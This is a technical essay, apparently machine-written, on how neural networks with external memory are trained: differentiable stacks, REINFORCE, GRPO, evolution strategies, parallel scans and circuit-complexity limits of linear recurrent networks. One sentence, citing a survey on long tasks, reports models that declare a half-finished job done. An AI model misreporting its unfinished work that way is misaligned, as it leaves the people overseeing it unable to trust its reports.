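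Chung and Siegelmann's network meets both the memory and computation requirements, but its stacks have no derivative, and they didn't train it. They showed that Grefenstette's differentiable stacks can imitate theirs, so those stacks are universal too. However, the proof uses pushes and pops of exactly 0 or 1, while Grefenstette's controller produces values strictly between them. Rounding these values after training removes the difference, if training has found the right program. Alternatively, a network can learn to choose exact pushes and pops by trial and error.

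### A grid instead of a head

Kaiser and Sutskever's Neural GPU, introduced in *Neural GPUs Learn Algorithms* (2015), has no head. It stores the input in a grid of numbers as long as the input and applies the same small update to every part of the grid in parallel. Each cell's new value depends only on its neighbourhood. The memory grows with the input, but the number of updates always equals the input's length, so the machine can't compute for arbitrarily long on a short input.

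As described in the first section, the Neural GPU trained on 20-bit numbers and then worked on 2,000-bit numbers in tests. It did this for addition as well as multiplication. An LSTM with attention couldn't multiply even at 20 bits.

The Neural GPU's success came from selected networks. *Improving the Neural GPU Architecture for Algorithm Learning* (Freivalds and Liepins, 2017) reports that only a tiny fraction of trained Neural GPUs generalize well. Its improved version learned binary multiplication in 800 training steps instead of 30,000, and every trained copy had an error below 1% on inputs 100 times longer than those in training. This largely solves the problem of training runs that fail to generalize, but an error below 1% still falls short of an exact algorithm.

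In *Extensions and Limitations of the Neural GPU*, Price, Zaremba and Sutskever (2016) found errors that random tests miss. A network that multiplied decimal numbers of up to 100 digits almost perfectly could get 2 × 2 right but fail when both 2s had many leading zeros. A random 100-digit string starts with 99 zeros about once in 10⁹⁹ draws, so no feasible random test would include this case.

### Does the type of memory predict success?

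In *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy* (2022), Delétang and colleagues compared architectures by training 20,910 models across 15 tasks. They trained the models on inputs of up to 40 symbols and tested them on inputs of up to 500. The Chomsky hierarchy ranks formal languages by the memory needed to recognise them. The lowest level needs only the states of a finite automaton, and the levels above it need, in order, a stack, a tape as long as the input, and an unlimited tape.

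Simple recurrent networks, and Transformers answering without a chain of thought, failed to generalize on tasks beyond the regular languages. LSTMs also managed tasks that need only counting. Only networks with a differentiable stack or tape generalized on tasks from the higher levels of the Chomsky hierarchy. More data and longer training didn't help an architecture with the wrong kind of memory to generalize, even when it fitted the training data perfectly. The study scored each architecture by its best run, so the results show what training can find, but not how reliably.

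Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) argue from this kind of evidence in *Exactness at Inference* that external memory makes a network exact only because a person has built the right structure into it. The stack and queue results support this, since people supplied the data structures. But the network with the double-ended queue learned a short program for using it in training, working out when to push and which end to use without being told.

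Some recent work also abandons learning the program. Leon (2026) reports in *Modular Neural Computer* that a Differentiable Neural Computer learned to find the minimum of a short array but was unreliable on much longer ones. Leon instead keeps the soft read formula, makes it almost perfectly sharp, and sets all the weights by hand. The resulting machine finds minima, sorts arrays and runs a search algorithm exactly, within a memory of fixed size. This shows that soft addressing can be precise enough for exact programs, but not that training could find them.

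Zhuge and colleagues instead removed the separate memory. Their prototypes are video models that generate a computer's screen and keep everything in a learned internal state. Training one on terminal recordings took about 15,000 GPU-hours on H100s. The models draw readable text and follow short command sequences, but their arithmetic is unreliable. On one set of symbolic tests, the score rose from 4% to 83% when the researchers rewrote the prompts. They took this as a sign that the model is better at displaying answers than at working them out.

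### Making the program itself smooth

*Geometry of Program Synthesis* (Clift, Murfet and Wallbridge, 2021) softens the program instead of the address. It starts from a universal Turing machine and replaces each symbol in the rule table on its tape with a probability distribution over symbols. The simulated tape and state then hold probabilities too, and the result after a fixed number of steps varies smoothly with the table. Ordinary programs are the tables in which every probability is 0 or 1.

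The bit-flipping machine shows what the derivatives measure. Suppose its rule for reading a 0 writes the wrong symbol with probability ε, and the other rules are certain. On a string with k zeros, k output cells are each wrong with probability ε, so the squared error is

L = k · ε²

At ε = 0 the gradient is zero, as at any smooth optimum. But the second derivative is 2k, so it is proportional to how often the run used the rule. If the inputs contain no zeros, the loss is flat in this direction because nothing in the data depends on the rule. If a program's output were wrong only when two such errors occurred together, the loss would grow as ε⁴ and the optimum would be much flatter.

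*Programs as Singularities* (Murfet and Troiani, 2025) relates the shape of the loss around a correct program to the combinations of errors that change its output. The loss can therefore have different shapes around two programs that always give the same answers, and a Bayesian learner, which weighs all programs by how well they fit the data, can favor one over the other.

These results describe what happens near a correct program, but a search usually starts far from one, where many entries of the rule table are uncertain at once, including those that move the head. Each uncertain move spreads the head's position over more of the tape, so over a long run a softened program blurs in the same way as a soft head.

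## Can a network learn to use memory through discrete actions?

A soft head blends the contents of many memory cells and needs more computation as the memory grows. A head that picks a single cell avoids both problems. It also suits outside tools, because a program can't open 0.7 of one file and 0.3 of another. But a discrete choice has a derivative of zero almost everywhere, so backpropagating through it gives no correction to the network's weights.

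### Sampling the actions

Reinforcement learning handles discrete actions by making the choice between them random. The network gives each possible action a probability, samples an action and later receives a reward. The probabilities change smoothly with the weights, even though the actions are discrete.

Let a be a whole sequence of actions, p(a) the probability that the network takes it, and R(a) its reward. The average reward is J = Σₐ p(a) · R(a), in which only p depends on the weights. Because ∇p = p · ∇log p,

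∇J = Σₐ R(a) · ∇p(a) = Σₐ p(a) · R(a) · ∇log p(a)

The last sum is an average over the network's own behaviour, so a program can estimate it by running the network many times. For a run of T actions, log p is a sum over the steps, and each run contributes

g = R · Σₜ ∇log p(aₜ | history before step t)

This is the score-function estimator, or REINFORCE, which Williams published in 1992. It needs no derivative of the tape, the file system or anything else that the actions affect.

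The tape head from the first section had a score of 0.30 for moving right. Suppose it now moves right with probability 1/(1 + e^(−0.30)) ≈ 0.574, and only a move to the left earns a reward, of 1. A run that moves right contributes 0 and a run that moves left contributes −0.574, so the average contribution is 0.426 × (−0.574) ≈ −0.24, and training correctly lowers the score.

The estimate is right on average but noisy, because every action in a run gets credit for the same reward, whether or not it helped. If each action is a coin flip, it adds +½ or −½ to the sum, and T independent flips give the sum a variance of T/4. In *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017) derive the same nearly linear growth for any task in which single actions have little influence on the reward. A run of 1,000 actions needs about a hundred times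 as many samples as a run of 10 for an equally precise estimate. This growth is still much slower than the exponential growth that Metz and colleagues found when they differentiated through a simulator.

Subtracting a baseline b, an estimate of the usual reward, from R reduces the noise in the gradient estimate. If every run earns 100 or 101, plain REINFORCE raises the probability of whatever the network did. With R − 100.5 in place of R, it makes runs that earn 101 more likely and runs that earn 100 less likely. The average gradient stays the same because ∇log p averages to zero.

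### Pretending that the choice was smooth

The straight-through estimator avoids most of this noise. The network makes a definite choice on the forward pass, but on the backward pass the training algorithm treats the threshold as if its output equalled its input. *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation* (2013) credits the idea to a lecture by Geoffrey Hinton.

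The straight-through estimate of the gradient is biased. Suppose a switch h can only be 0 or 1, and the loss is (h − 0.4)². The better setting is 0, with a loss of 0.16 against 0.36. But at h = 0 the derivative of the loss is −0.8, so the straight-through rule raises the switch's score until it flips to 1, which more than doubles the loss. According to the 2013 paper, the estimate has the right sign for a single layer, but this isn't guaranteed for more layers. However, the sign can be wrong even for a single layer when the loss is curved, as in this example.

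*MuProp* (2015) reports that the straight-through estimator works well in practice, although an unbiased alternative did significantly better on certain tasks. In *Training single-electron and single-photon stochastic physical neural networks* (2026), networks that used the simplest version of the straight-through estimator in their hidden layer stalled below about 93% accuracy, while those that used another estimator there exceeded 98%.

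A memory network could read one cell on the forward pass and use the derivative of a soft read on the backward pass. It would then need the contents of every cell it might have read, so training would again take about as much computation as soft memory. This method can't be used with a search engine or a file system, because neither provides such a derivative.

### When almost every attempt fails

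REINFORCE learns nothing from a run with zero reward, and if only a perfect result receives a reward, runs of long programs almost always end with zero. A policy that picks the right action 99% of the time completes 1,000 steps without an error about 4 times in 100,000 (0.99¹⁰⁰⁰). To succeed half the time, it would have to pick the right action 99.93% of the time.

If an untrained network chooses at random among 10 actions at each step, it finds a given 20-step program on average once in 10²⁰ tries. At a billion tries per second, that takes about 3,000 years.

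A curriculum that starts with short tasks and gradually lengthens them can avoid this search. If each stage requires only one new choice among 10 options, finding all 20 correct choices takes about 200 tries, but real tasks rarely divide into such stages.

### Early machines with discrete heads

*Reinforcement Learning Neural Turing Machines* (Zaremba and Sutskever, 2015) gave an LSTM controller an input tape, a memory tape and an output tape. It used REINFORCE to train the head movements and ordinary backpropagation to train what the controller wrote, including the 35 real numbers in each memory cell, so gradients still passed through the stored contents. The amount of computation per step no longer depended on the size of the memory, and the design is Turing-complete given unlimited time and tape.

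The controller learned to copy a sequence, remove duplicates, reverse a sequence, and repeat one two or three times. It also learned to reverse a sequence when its input head could only move forward, which forced it to store the symbols on the memory tape. The curriculum lengthened the sequences whenever the error rate fell below 20%, and always included some of the hardest lengths. Without a curriculum, the controller could not learn the three harder tasks on sequences longer than about five symbols.

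Even with it, the plain LSTM learned only copying and removing duplicates. The other tasks required a controller with a built-in path for copying symbols from the input to the memory and the output. Training failed on long addition in base 3 and on repeating a sequence with a forward-only input head. The controller got reasonable results on sorting, but by an ad hoc method that relied on its internal state. Zaremba and Sutskever conclude that learning memory access with REINFORCE is difficult, and note that none of the tasks they solved needs more than linear time.

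*Learning Simple Algorithms from Examples* (Zaremba, Mikolov and colleagues, 2015) replaced REINFORCE with Q-learning, which estimates the future reward of each action and usually takes the action with the highest estimate. The six tasks were copying, reversing, following arrows on a grid, adding two numbers, adding three numbers, and multiplying by a single digit. The controller received a reward of 1 for each correct digit, and the run ended at the first mistake. These frequent rewards make the search far easier than a single reward at the end would.

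Standard Q-learning still failed on most of the tasks. The group then rescaled its value estimates by the number of digits left, relied more on actual rewards than on predicted ones, and penalised high values for wrong actions. With these changes and a suitable controller, 80% to 100% of training runs on each task succeeded at 100 digits. Adding three numbers also required a special curriculum that began with sums that needed no carrying. At 1,000 digits, multiplication failed in every run.

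To test whether the search caused the poor generalization, the group also trained controllers on the correct moves. Their accuracy on very long inputs fell in much the same way. LSTMs trained to reverse up to 10 symbols had learned to turn after about 10 steps instead of at the end marker. A feed-forward controller has no internal memory, so it couldn't learn this shortcut, and it did generalize to longer inputs. Solving the problem of gradient-free choices therefore doesn't solve poor length generalization.

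This second system's design includes a memory interface, but the experiments didn't use it. Across both papers, forward-only reversal is the only solved task that required storing data in an external memory and reading it back. Papazov and colleagues later returned to a controller with an external tape, but trained it on records of an expert's steps.

### Gradient descent against program solvers

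Another way to get a short exact program is to search for it directly. *TerpreT* (Gaunt, Brockschmidt and colleagues, 2016) compared this approach with gradient descent on the same problems. Its language describes a machine with blanks where the program should go. The gradient-descent method fills each blank with a probability distribution and gradually improves it. The other methods keep the blanks discrete, and include Z3, a solver for logical formulas, and SKETCH, a program-synthesis system.

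There were twelve tasks, each with at most 16 input–output examples. SKETCH solved all twelve within the four-hour limit, Z3 solved eight, and gradient descent found a correct program at least once for six. Here are some of the results:

| Task | Possible programs | Successful gradient runs (default / best settings) | Z3 | SKETCH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invert bits, Turing machine | 10⁴ | 100% / 100% | 0.7 s | 3.1 s |
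| Subtract one, Turing machine | 10⁹ | 5% / 25% | 1.6 s | 3.3 s |
| Subtract one, branching code | 10¹⁹ | 0% / 5% | none in 4 h | 559 s |
| Two-bit adder, circuit | 10²² | 0% / 0% | 174 s | 355 s |

Gradient descent reliably found the program that flips bits. For subtraction on a Turing machine, each run with default settings took 163 seconds and only one in twenty succeeded, so finding a solution took nearly an hour on average. Z3 solved the same problem in less than two seconds.

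A simpler puzzle shows one reason for the failures. The learner has to find a string of K bits from the parity of each neighbouring pair (whether the two bits differ). Flipping every bit leaves all the parities unchanged, so the learner can reach one version of the string in one stretch and the opposite version in the next, which makes the parity wrong where they meet. Correcting it means flipping a whole stretch at once, and each small step towards that increases the loss. The number of these local minima grows exponentially with K. With default settings, the success rate fell from 100% at K = 4 to 14% at K = 16 and zero at K = 32. In the full version of the paper, Gaunt, Kushman and colleagues (2016) report that adding noise to the gradients helped considerably, and that gradient descent did best when the program had redundant parts.

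These problems are tiny and free of noise, which suits solvers. But they show that making a program differentiable doesn't make it easy to find.

### Language models that use tools

A language model also acts by discrete choices, since it picks one token at a time. Some of its tokens form commands that edit a file or run a program, which gives it a memory outside its context window, though no gradient passes through the files. In 2026, developers first train such agents to imitate text and recorded actions, then use reinforcement learning on results that a program can check, such as whether code passes its tests.

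*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes GRPO (group relative policy optimization) as fast becoming the standard method. The model attempts the same task G times, and each attempt's reward is compared with the group's:

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of R) / (standard deviation of R)

Aᵢ then replaces R in the REINFORCE formula, so the group's mean is in effect the baseline. There are also limits on how far one update can move the model.

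If all G attempts fail, or all succeed, every Aᵢ is zero. *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the probability of a useful group when each attempt succeeds with probability p:

1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

For groups of eight, this is 83% at p = 0.2, about 8% at p = 0.01 and 0.8% at p = 0.001. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a training run in which the task was too hard for the base model, so every attempt failed and the reward was exactly zero for 156 steps.

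Pretraining helps because the model starts with good guesses instead of random choices. If a pretrained model picks the right action 90% of the time, it completes a 20-step program in 12% of attempts, compared with one in 10²⁰ for random choice. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) tested how learning depends on the base model's initial success rate. Four methods, some with extra credit for intermediate steps, learned nothing on a task that the base model never solved. All four succeeded when the base model's initial success rate was about 20%.

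Two theoretical results also give reason to expect this. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (2025) proves, for a simplified class of language models, that how well the pretrained model already covers good answers sets a lower bound on the running time of exploration. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that in some problems, learning from final results alone takes exponentially more data than learning from feedback at every step. The EPFL group's label "Uninformative Gradients" therefore fits an untrained controller with one distant reward much better than it fits a pretrained agent.

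### Compute and errors on long tasks

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic ESOpt*, measured the computation and time needed to train a model with 4 billion weights to fill in Sudoku puzzles one cell at a time, with a reward only for a complete solution. Increasing the number of empty cells from 5 to 15 raised the computation for GRPO training from 3.2 × 10¹⁸ to 10.9 × 10¹⁸ operations, and the time on four H100 processors from 5.4 to 19 hours. Both rose roughly in proportion to the number of moves because the model needed to see only the current board, which served as its memory.

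Agents that keep their whole history in the context don't get this saving. Backpropagation stops at the files but still has to pass through the text, and *Cooperative Coevolution for Resource-Constrained Agentic LLM Post-Training* (2026) identifies the memory this takes as a bottleneck for long runs.

Small errors also add up. *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* (2026) trained a model with 1.7 billion weights to imitate four-step tasks perfectly. On eight-step tasks, the model chose 69% of actions correctly when shown a correct history, but completed only 25% of the tasks when acting on its own. It completed none of the 16-step tasks. If its errors were independent, it would have completed about 5% of the eight-step tasks, so the errors seem to cluster in certain tasks. The 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ calculation is therefore too pessimistic for some agents, especially those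 that can run a test and repair a mistake.

Much larger models have related trouble on tasks that take hours. The survey *The Horizon Gap* (2026) describes models that lose track of an earlier decision, declare a half-finished job done or drift from the goal. Developers have gone back to curricula to deal with long tasks. *KLong* (2026) first trains an agent to imitate pieces of long runs, then applies reinforcement learning with gradually longer time limits.

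### Perturbing the weights instead

Evolution strategies explore without sampling actions. The algorithm makes n copies of the network, adds random noise εᵢ to the weights of each, scores a complete run, and moves the weights towards the noise that scored well:

θ ← θ + η · (1/(nσ)) · Σᵢ Rᵢ · εᵢ

Here σ is the size of the noise. Each copy draws its noise once per run, so the formula has no sum over T actions and its variance doesn't grow with T in the same way. The estimate also needs no backpropagation. Metz and colleagues noted that such estimates get less efficient as the number of weights grows, but according to Salimans and colleagues, efficiency depends on how many directions affect the task.

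That number seems to be small for pretrained models. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) trained models with billions of weights using only 30 copies per update. On Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, a 3-billion-weight model rose from 10% to 60.5%, compared with 32.5% under GRPO. Another model rose from 0.1% to 14.4%, while the reinforcement learning methods left it at or below 0.5%.

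On the Sudoku task, Zheng and colleagues found that the advantage depended on length:

| Training method | GPU memory needed | 5 cells | 10 cells | 15 cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 GB | 64% | 31% | 10% |
| PPO | 89 GB | 91% | 56% | 0% |
| GRPO, better settings | 59 GB | 85% | 68% | 41% |
| Evolution strategies | 8 GB | 90% | 63% | 53% |

PPO relies on a second network to predict rewards, and that network never learned to do so on the longest puzzles. The lead of evolution strategies over GRPO is less certain, because they solved about 17 of the 32 test puzzles and GRPO solved about 13. Evolution strategies also stop learning if every attempt fails, because they need some copies to score better than others.

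The method needs only scores, so it can train networks that have no usable derivative. In *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025) made the method more efficient by giving the noise a simple structure, and trained a recurrent language model from scratch using only integers. With about a million copies per update, the model reached 3.40 bits per byte of text (lower is better), compared with 3.58 for a Transformer trained with plain gradient descent, which is a weak method for Transformers. In *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, Kaya and Hashemi (2026) halved the number of runs needed per noise direction and improved results in 11 of 14 tests on pretrained models with up to 14 billion weights.

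## Does training in parallel limit what a recurrent network can compute?

Every training method has to run the network, and an ordinary recurrent network can't start a step until it has finished the one before. A modern graphics processor has about 10,000 cores, and a long chain of small steps leaves most of them idle. A Transformer avoids this during training because it has the whole text in advance and can work on all the tokens at once. Some recurrent networks can now do the same because each new state is a linear function of the old one.

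### Four steps in two rounds

A linear recurrent network updates its state by

hₜ = Aₜ · hₜ₋₁ + bₜ

The network computes the matrix Aₜ and the vector bₜ from the current input, but not from the state. Suppose the state is a single number h that starts at h₀ = 1. If we write it as the pair (h, 1), each step multiplies the pair by a 2 × 2 matrix.

| Step | Rule | Matrix | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
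| 1 | h₁ = 2h₀ + 1 | M₁ = [2 1; 0 1] | 3 |
| 2 | h₂ = 3h₁ | M₂ = [3 0; 0 1] | 9 |
| 3 | h₃ = h₂ + 4 | M₃ = [1 4; 0 1] | 13 |
| 4 | h₄ = 2h₃ + 5 | M₄ = [2 5; 0 1] | 31 |

The grouping of a matrix product doesn't affect its value, so two processors can each combine a pair of steps at the same time:

M₂M₁ = [6 3; 0 1] and M₄M₃ = [2 13; 0 1]

In the second round, one multiplication joins the pairs:

(M₄M₃)(M₂M₁) = [12 19; 0 1]

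This gives h₄ = 12 · 1 + 19 = 31, as before. Another processor can compute M₃(M₂M₁) = [6 7; 0 1] in the same round, which gives h₃ = 13. This procedure is called a parallel scan. Each round doubles the number of steps that one matrix covers, so a million steps take 20 rounds if there are enough processors. Gonzalez (2026), in *Unifying Optimization and Dynamics to Parallelize Sequential Computation*, traces the method to 1973, when Harold Stone developed it for one of the first massively parallel computers.

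A nonlinear rule usually has no such shortcut. If hₜ = hₜ₋₁² + xₜ, two steps combine into a polynomial of degree 4, and 20 steps into one of degree 2²⁰, about a million. The combined rule soon becomes far longer than the step-by-step computation. Gonzalez reports that Hyafil and Kung showed in 1975 that linear recurrences gain from parallel processors, while recurrences built from rational functions of higher degree in general do not.

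The scan multiplies matrices together, which takes about d³ multiplications for two full d × d matrices. Applying one such matrix to a state of d numbers takes only about d². Designers therefore restrict the form of Aₜ, which affects what the network can compute. A diagonal matrix requires the least computation, because it just multiplies each number in the state by its own factor.

### The parallelism trade-off

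In *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022), Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a Transformer whose precision grows logarithmically with input length can solve only problems in TC0 when it answers without intermediate steps. These problems can be solved by constant-depth circuits, which finish in constant time given enough processors. They suggested that any architecture parallel enough to train at massive scale would probably have similar limits. Their theorem covers only Transformers, but linear recurrent networks can be used to test the broader claim.

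The comparison needs a finer measure of parallel time. In real hardware a gate has only a few inputs, so theorists also study circuits in which each gate has at most two. NC1 contains the problems that such circuits can solve with polynomial size and depth proportional to log n. NC2 allows depth proportional to log² n. For inputs of 64,000 to a million tokens, log n is about 16 to 20 and log² n is about 256 to 400. TC0 lies inside NC1, and most theorists expect NC1 to be larger, though nobody has proved it.

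### Which linear networks can track state?

Suppose someone shuffles five cups and we have to say where each one ends up. This is a state-tracking problem, because the arrangement of the cups is the state of a finite automaton. It is NC1-complete, meaning that every problem in NC1 can be translated into it by a very simple procedure. If a network limited to TC0 could solve it for any number of shuffles, TC0 and NC1 would be the same class.

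Diagonal networks have trouble with cups because their factors commute. Multiplying by 2 and then 3 gives the same result as multiplying by 3 and then 2, but the final arrangement of the cups depends on the order of the swaps. The added vectors bₜ and further layers recover some information about order, but *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (2024) proved that S4 and Mamba, two well-known linear designs, stay within TC0. Unless TC0 equals NC1, these models can't reliably follow chess moves in certain notations, evaluate code or track characters through a long story. Both also did poorly at state tracking in experiments.

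A simpler task is parity, deciding whether a string contains an even number of 1s. One number is enough if the network can multiply it by −1 at every 1, but many designs only allow factors between 0 and 1. DeltaNet, a popular non-diagonal design, has the same problem in its original form. Its matrix is

Aₜ = I − βₜ · kₜkₜᵀ

where I is the identity matrix and kₜ is a vector of length 1. The matrix multiplies the part of the state along kₜ by 1 − βₜ, its eigenvalue in that direction, and leaves the rest alone. Grazzi, Siems and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues*, showed that at fixed precision DeltaNet can't recognise parity with β between 0 and 1, but can if β may go up to 2.

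The wider range also lets DeltaNet swap two numbers. With k = (1, −1)/√2 and β = 2, the matrix becomes [0 1; 1 0], which swaps the state's two entries. Any shuffle of five cups takes at most four swaps. *DeltaProduct* (2025) applies several DeltaNet steps per token, which lets a single layer learn to track five cups, while a single layer of plain DeltaNet learns only parity. Negative factors don't help diagonal networks as much. With real factors and finite precision, these networks can't count modulo 3, because repeating the same input makes each number in the state settle or alternate between two values rather than cycle through three.

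RWKV-7 resembles DeltaNet, but its matrix doesn't have to be symmetric, so one step can merge two entries as well as swap them. Simulating an automaton requires merging when two of its states lead to the same next state. Merrill, Jiang and colleagues proved in *Why Are Linear RNNs More Parallelizable?* (2026) that four layers of either DeltaNet or RWKV-7 can simulate any weighted finite automaton. A weighted automaton multiplies numerical weights along each path through its states and adds up the results, so ordinary finite automata are a special case.

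*Structured Sparse Transition Matrices to Enable State Tracking in State-Space Models* (2025) introduced a more direct approach, permutation–diagonal networks. Their transition matrix is Aₜ = PₜDₜ, where Dₜ is diagonal and each column of Pₜ has a single 1, whose row gives the new position of one number in the network's state. A network with d numbers in its state can represent an automaton with d states by using a 1 to mark the automaton's current state. The product of two such matrices has the same form, so the scan still takes little computation.

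### The limit for linear networks

Merrill and colleagues also found that every linear recurrent network, however it parametrises Aₜ, can recognise only languages in a class called PNC1. A language is in PNC1 if a family of arithmetic circuits, with polynomial size and depth proportional to log n, outputs a positive number for exactly the strings in the language. Arithmetic circuits have gates that add, subtract and multiply whole numbers in place of logic gates.

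The proof uses the same structure as the parallel scan. Each output of a linear network is a sum of products of matrices, so a tree of additions and multiplications can compute it in about log n levels, and a final check finds its sign. The limit is slightly lower at logarithmic precision, because the output can take only polynomially many values and the circuit can test for each one separately.

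One arithmetic gate can require several levels of ordinary logic gates, because a number may have on the order of n digits after n multiplications, and multiplying numbers that long takes more than one level. The best known conversion gives a depth proportional to log n · log\* n, where log\* n is the number of times one must take the logarithm to get from n down to 1. Merrill and colleagues put this extra factor at 3 for sequences of 64,000 to a million tokens. The usual definition gives 4 or 5, but either value is much smaller than the extra factor of 16 to 20 for log² n.

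DeltaNet and RWKV-7 reach this limit. They can multiply a long sequence of 3 × 3 matrices and test the sign of an entry in the result, which is a PNC1-complete problem. Permutation–diagonal networks stay within NC1. The DeltaNet network constructed in the proof is impractical, however. It collects 78 matrices at a time and looks up their next processing step in a table indexed by the last 1,404 tokens. The proof requires only that this table be finite, and with three possible values per token it has more than 10⁶⁶⁹ entries.

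So the trade-off between parallelism and computational power that Merrill and Sabharwal described is less strict than it seems from the Transformer alone. If TC0 and NC1 differ, a linear recurrent network can use very little extra parallel time to solve problems that a Transformer can't solve without intermediate steps.

### What nonlinear networks add

A nonlinear network's next operation can depend on its current state. Merrill and colleagues show why this is useful with a path-following task. The input gives a start node, a target node and a list of one-way links sorted by their first node. Each node has at most one outgoing link, which always leads to a higher-numbered node. Take the links 1→3, 2→4, 3→6 and 4→5, with start 1 and target 6. The network begins at node 1, moves to 3, skips the second link, moves to 6, which is the target, and skips the last link. It only has to store the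 current node and compare it with the first node of each link.

This task is L-complete. L is the class of problems that a Turing machine can solve with read-only input and working memory proportional to log n. A one-layer nonlinear network can solve the task using counters whose precision also grows as log n. The best known circuits for L-complete problems need depth log² n. Unless shallower circuits exist, some nonlinear networks take about log n times as long to run in parallel as a Transformer, and no linear network can solve the task.

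A single linear layer can't output the exact answers to this problem once the number of nodes, n, exceeds the fixed size of the network's state, d. A linear network can track a finite automaton by giving each state its own number, but here the number of possible nodes grows with the input. If the list of links is empty, the right answer is 1 when the start and target are the same and 0 otherwise. For n nodes, these answers form the n × n identity matrix, which has rank n, but a linear readout of d numbers can produce a table of rank at most d. This argument needs no unproved assumption, but it doesn't extend to several layers.

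With polynomial precision, nonlinear networks can solve P-complete problems. The proof follows Siegelmann and Sontag in storing stacks in digits, but it uses ordinary binary, which fails for long stacks, so it needs their base-4 code or something similar. With that correction, it still follows that no method can run all such networks in parallel time bounded by some fixed power of log n, unless every problem in P has circuits of that depth.

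| Network, answering in one pass | Hardest problems it can solve | Known circuit depth |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, S4, Mamba | within TC0 | log n |
| Permutation–diagonal | NC1-complete | log n |
| DeltaNet, RWKV-7 | PNC1-complete | log n · log\* n |
| Nonlinear, logarithmic precision | L-complete | log² n |
| Nonlinear, polynomial precision | P-complete | no power of log n known |

At fixed precision the separation disappears, because every recurrent network is then a finite automaton, which some linear network can simulate. But that linear network may have to be enormous. A nonlinear network that stores 256 16-bit numbers can have 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ states, far too many to build a linear network with one number per state. The theory that assumes logarithmic precision therefore seems the better guide to practice.

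### Do trained networks follow the theory?

Merrill and colleagues trained five kinds of two-layer network on 70,000 examples with sizes from 1 to 100, then tested them on 10,000 examples in each of three size ranges: 1 to 100, 101 to 200 and 201 to 300.

On path following, all five networks did well at the training sizes. Only the nonlinear network stayed nearly perfect in the two longer ranges, while DeltaNet, RWKV-7, Mamba and the Transformer got much worse. The paper presents this as what the theory predicts, but its test graphs allow a shortcut. The generator divides the nodes from 0 to n into two groups and links each node to the next one in its group. The task is to decide whether a path leads from 0 to n. Nodes i and i + 1 are in the same group exactly when a link joins them, so the answer is yes if the number of consecutive node pairs without a link is even.

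For example, the groups {0, 1, 4, 5} and {2, 3} give the links 0→1, 1→4, 4→5 and 2→3. Two neighbouring pairs, 1–2 and 3–4, have no link, and because two is even, a path leads from 0 to 5. Checking this takes only a parity count, which is in TC0, so the complexity results can't explain why the other networks failed on these graphs. The nonlinear network learned a rule that kept working on longer inputs, but the rule may not have been path following.

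The matrix task gives better support. Each input was a sequence of 3 × 3 matrices with entries of −1, 0 or 1. In one version, the networks had to compute an entry of the product modulo a fixed prime. DeltaNet, RWKV-7 and the nonlinear network were nearly perfect at the training lengths and lost only some accuracy on longer sequences. Mamba and the Transformer did poorly at every length. Because the product has only finitely many possible values modulo a fixed prime, this version tests state tracking.

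The other version used ordinary whole numbers, and the networks had to determine whether one entry of the product was zero. The same three networks stayed perfect or nearly perfect up to length 300, three times the length of the longest training example. The Transformer's accuracy fell sharply beyond the training lengths, and Mamba's remained well below that of those three networks. So gradient descent found good solutions in two layers, without anything like the giant table in the proof.

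### Guessing the whole run at once

A nonlinear network can still use a parallel scan if it starts from a guess. Newton's method solves a hard equation by repeatedly replacing it with a linear one. Here it guesses all the states, approximates each step by a straight line around the guess, and solves the resulting linear recurrence:

hₜ(new) = F(hₜ₋₁(old)) + Jₜ · (hₜ₋₁(new) − hₜ₋₁(old))

F is the network's step and Jₜ is its Jacobian at the old guess. Take F(h) = h²/4 + 1 with h₀ = 1, and guess that every state is 1:

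| | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| After one iteration | 1.25 | 1.375 | 1.4375 |
| After two iterations | 1.25 | 1.390625 | 1.48340 |
| Correct values | 1.25 | 1.390625 | 1.48346 |

Each iteration makes at least one more state exact, so the method always finishes within T iterations. Taking all T is no better than running the network normally, so the method helps only if far fewer are enough. Gonzalez notes that Newton's method and the parallel scan had existed for at least thirty years before two groups combined them in 2023. One of the resulting algorithms is called DEER.

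Gonzalez and colleagues worked out when a few iterations are enough. Add up the squares of the mismatches between each guessed state and the one that the network would compute from its predecessor. A constant μ measures how steeply half of this total rises away from the correct run. If the remaining mismatch has size r, the guessed run can be wrong by at most r/√μ. For a run of T steps, they proved that

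(1/a) · (e^λ − 1)/(e^(λT) − 1) ≤ √μ ≤ min(1, (1/b) · e^(−λ(T−1)))

Here λ is the Lyapunov exponent, the average rate at which small differences grow or shrink. The constants a ≥ 1 and b ≤ 1 allow for temporary departures from that rate.

With a = b = 1 and λ = −0.1, √μ is at least 0.095 for a run of any length, so the error is at most about 10.5 times the mismatch. With λ = 0.1 and T = 1,000 instead, √μ is below 5 × 10⁻⁴⁴, and a guess can satisfy almost every equation and still be completely wrong. For example, if the first state is slightly off and every later state follows correctly from it, the only mismatch is the tiny one at the start, but the guess moves exponentially further from the correct run.

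For networks with negative λ, the number of iterations can grow as slowly as log T. Each iteration needs a scan of log T rounds, so the total number of rounds can grow as slowly as (log T)². On an H100 processor, DEER was about ten times faster than step-by-step evaluation for predictable networks and about ten times slower for unpredictable ones.

Gonzalez and colleagues also applied it to simulations of chaotic systems over 30,000 steps. They compared each system with an observer, a second system that uses measurements of the first to correct its own state.

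| System | λ, system | Iterations | λ, observer | Iterations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABC flow | 0.16 | 4,243 | −0.08 | 3 |
| Chua's circuit | 0.02 | 697 | −1.37 | 14 |
| Lorenz | 1.02 | 30,000 | −6.28 | 3 |
| Rössler | 0.01 | 29,288 | −0.07 | 7 |

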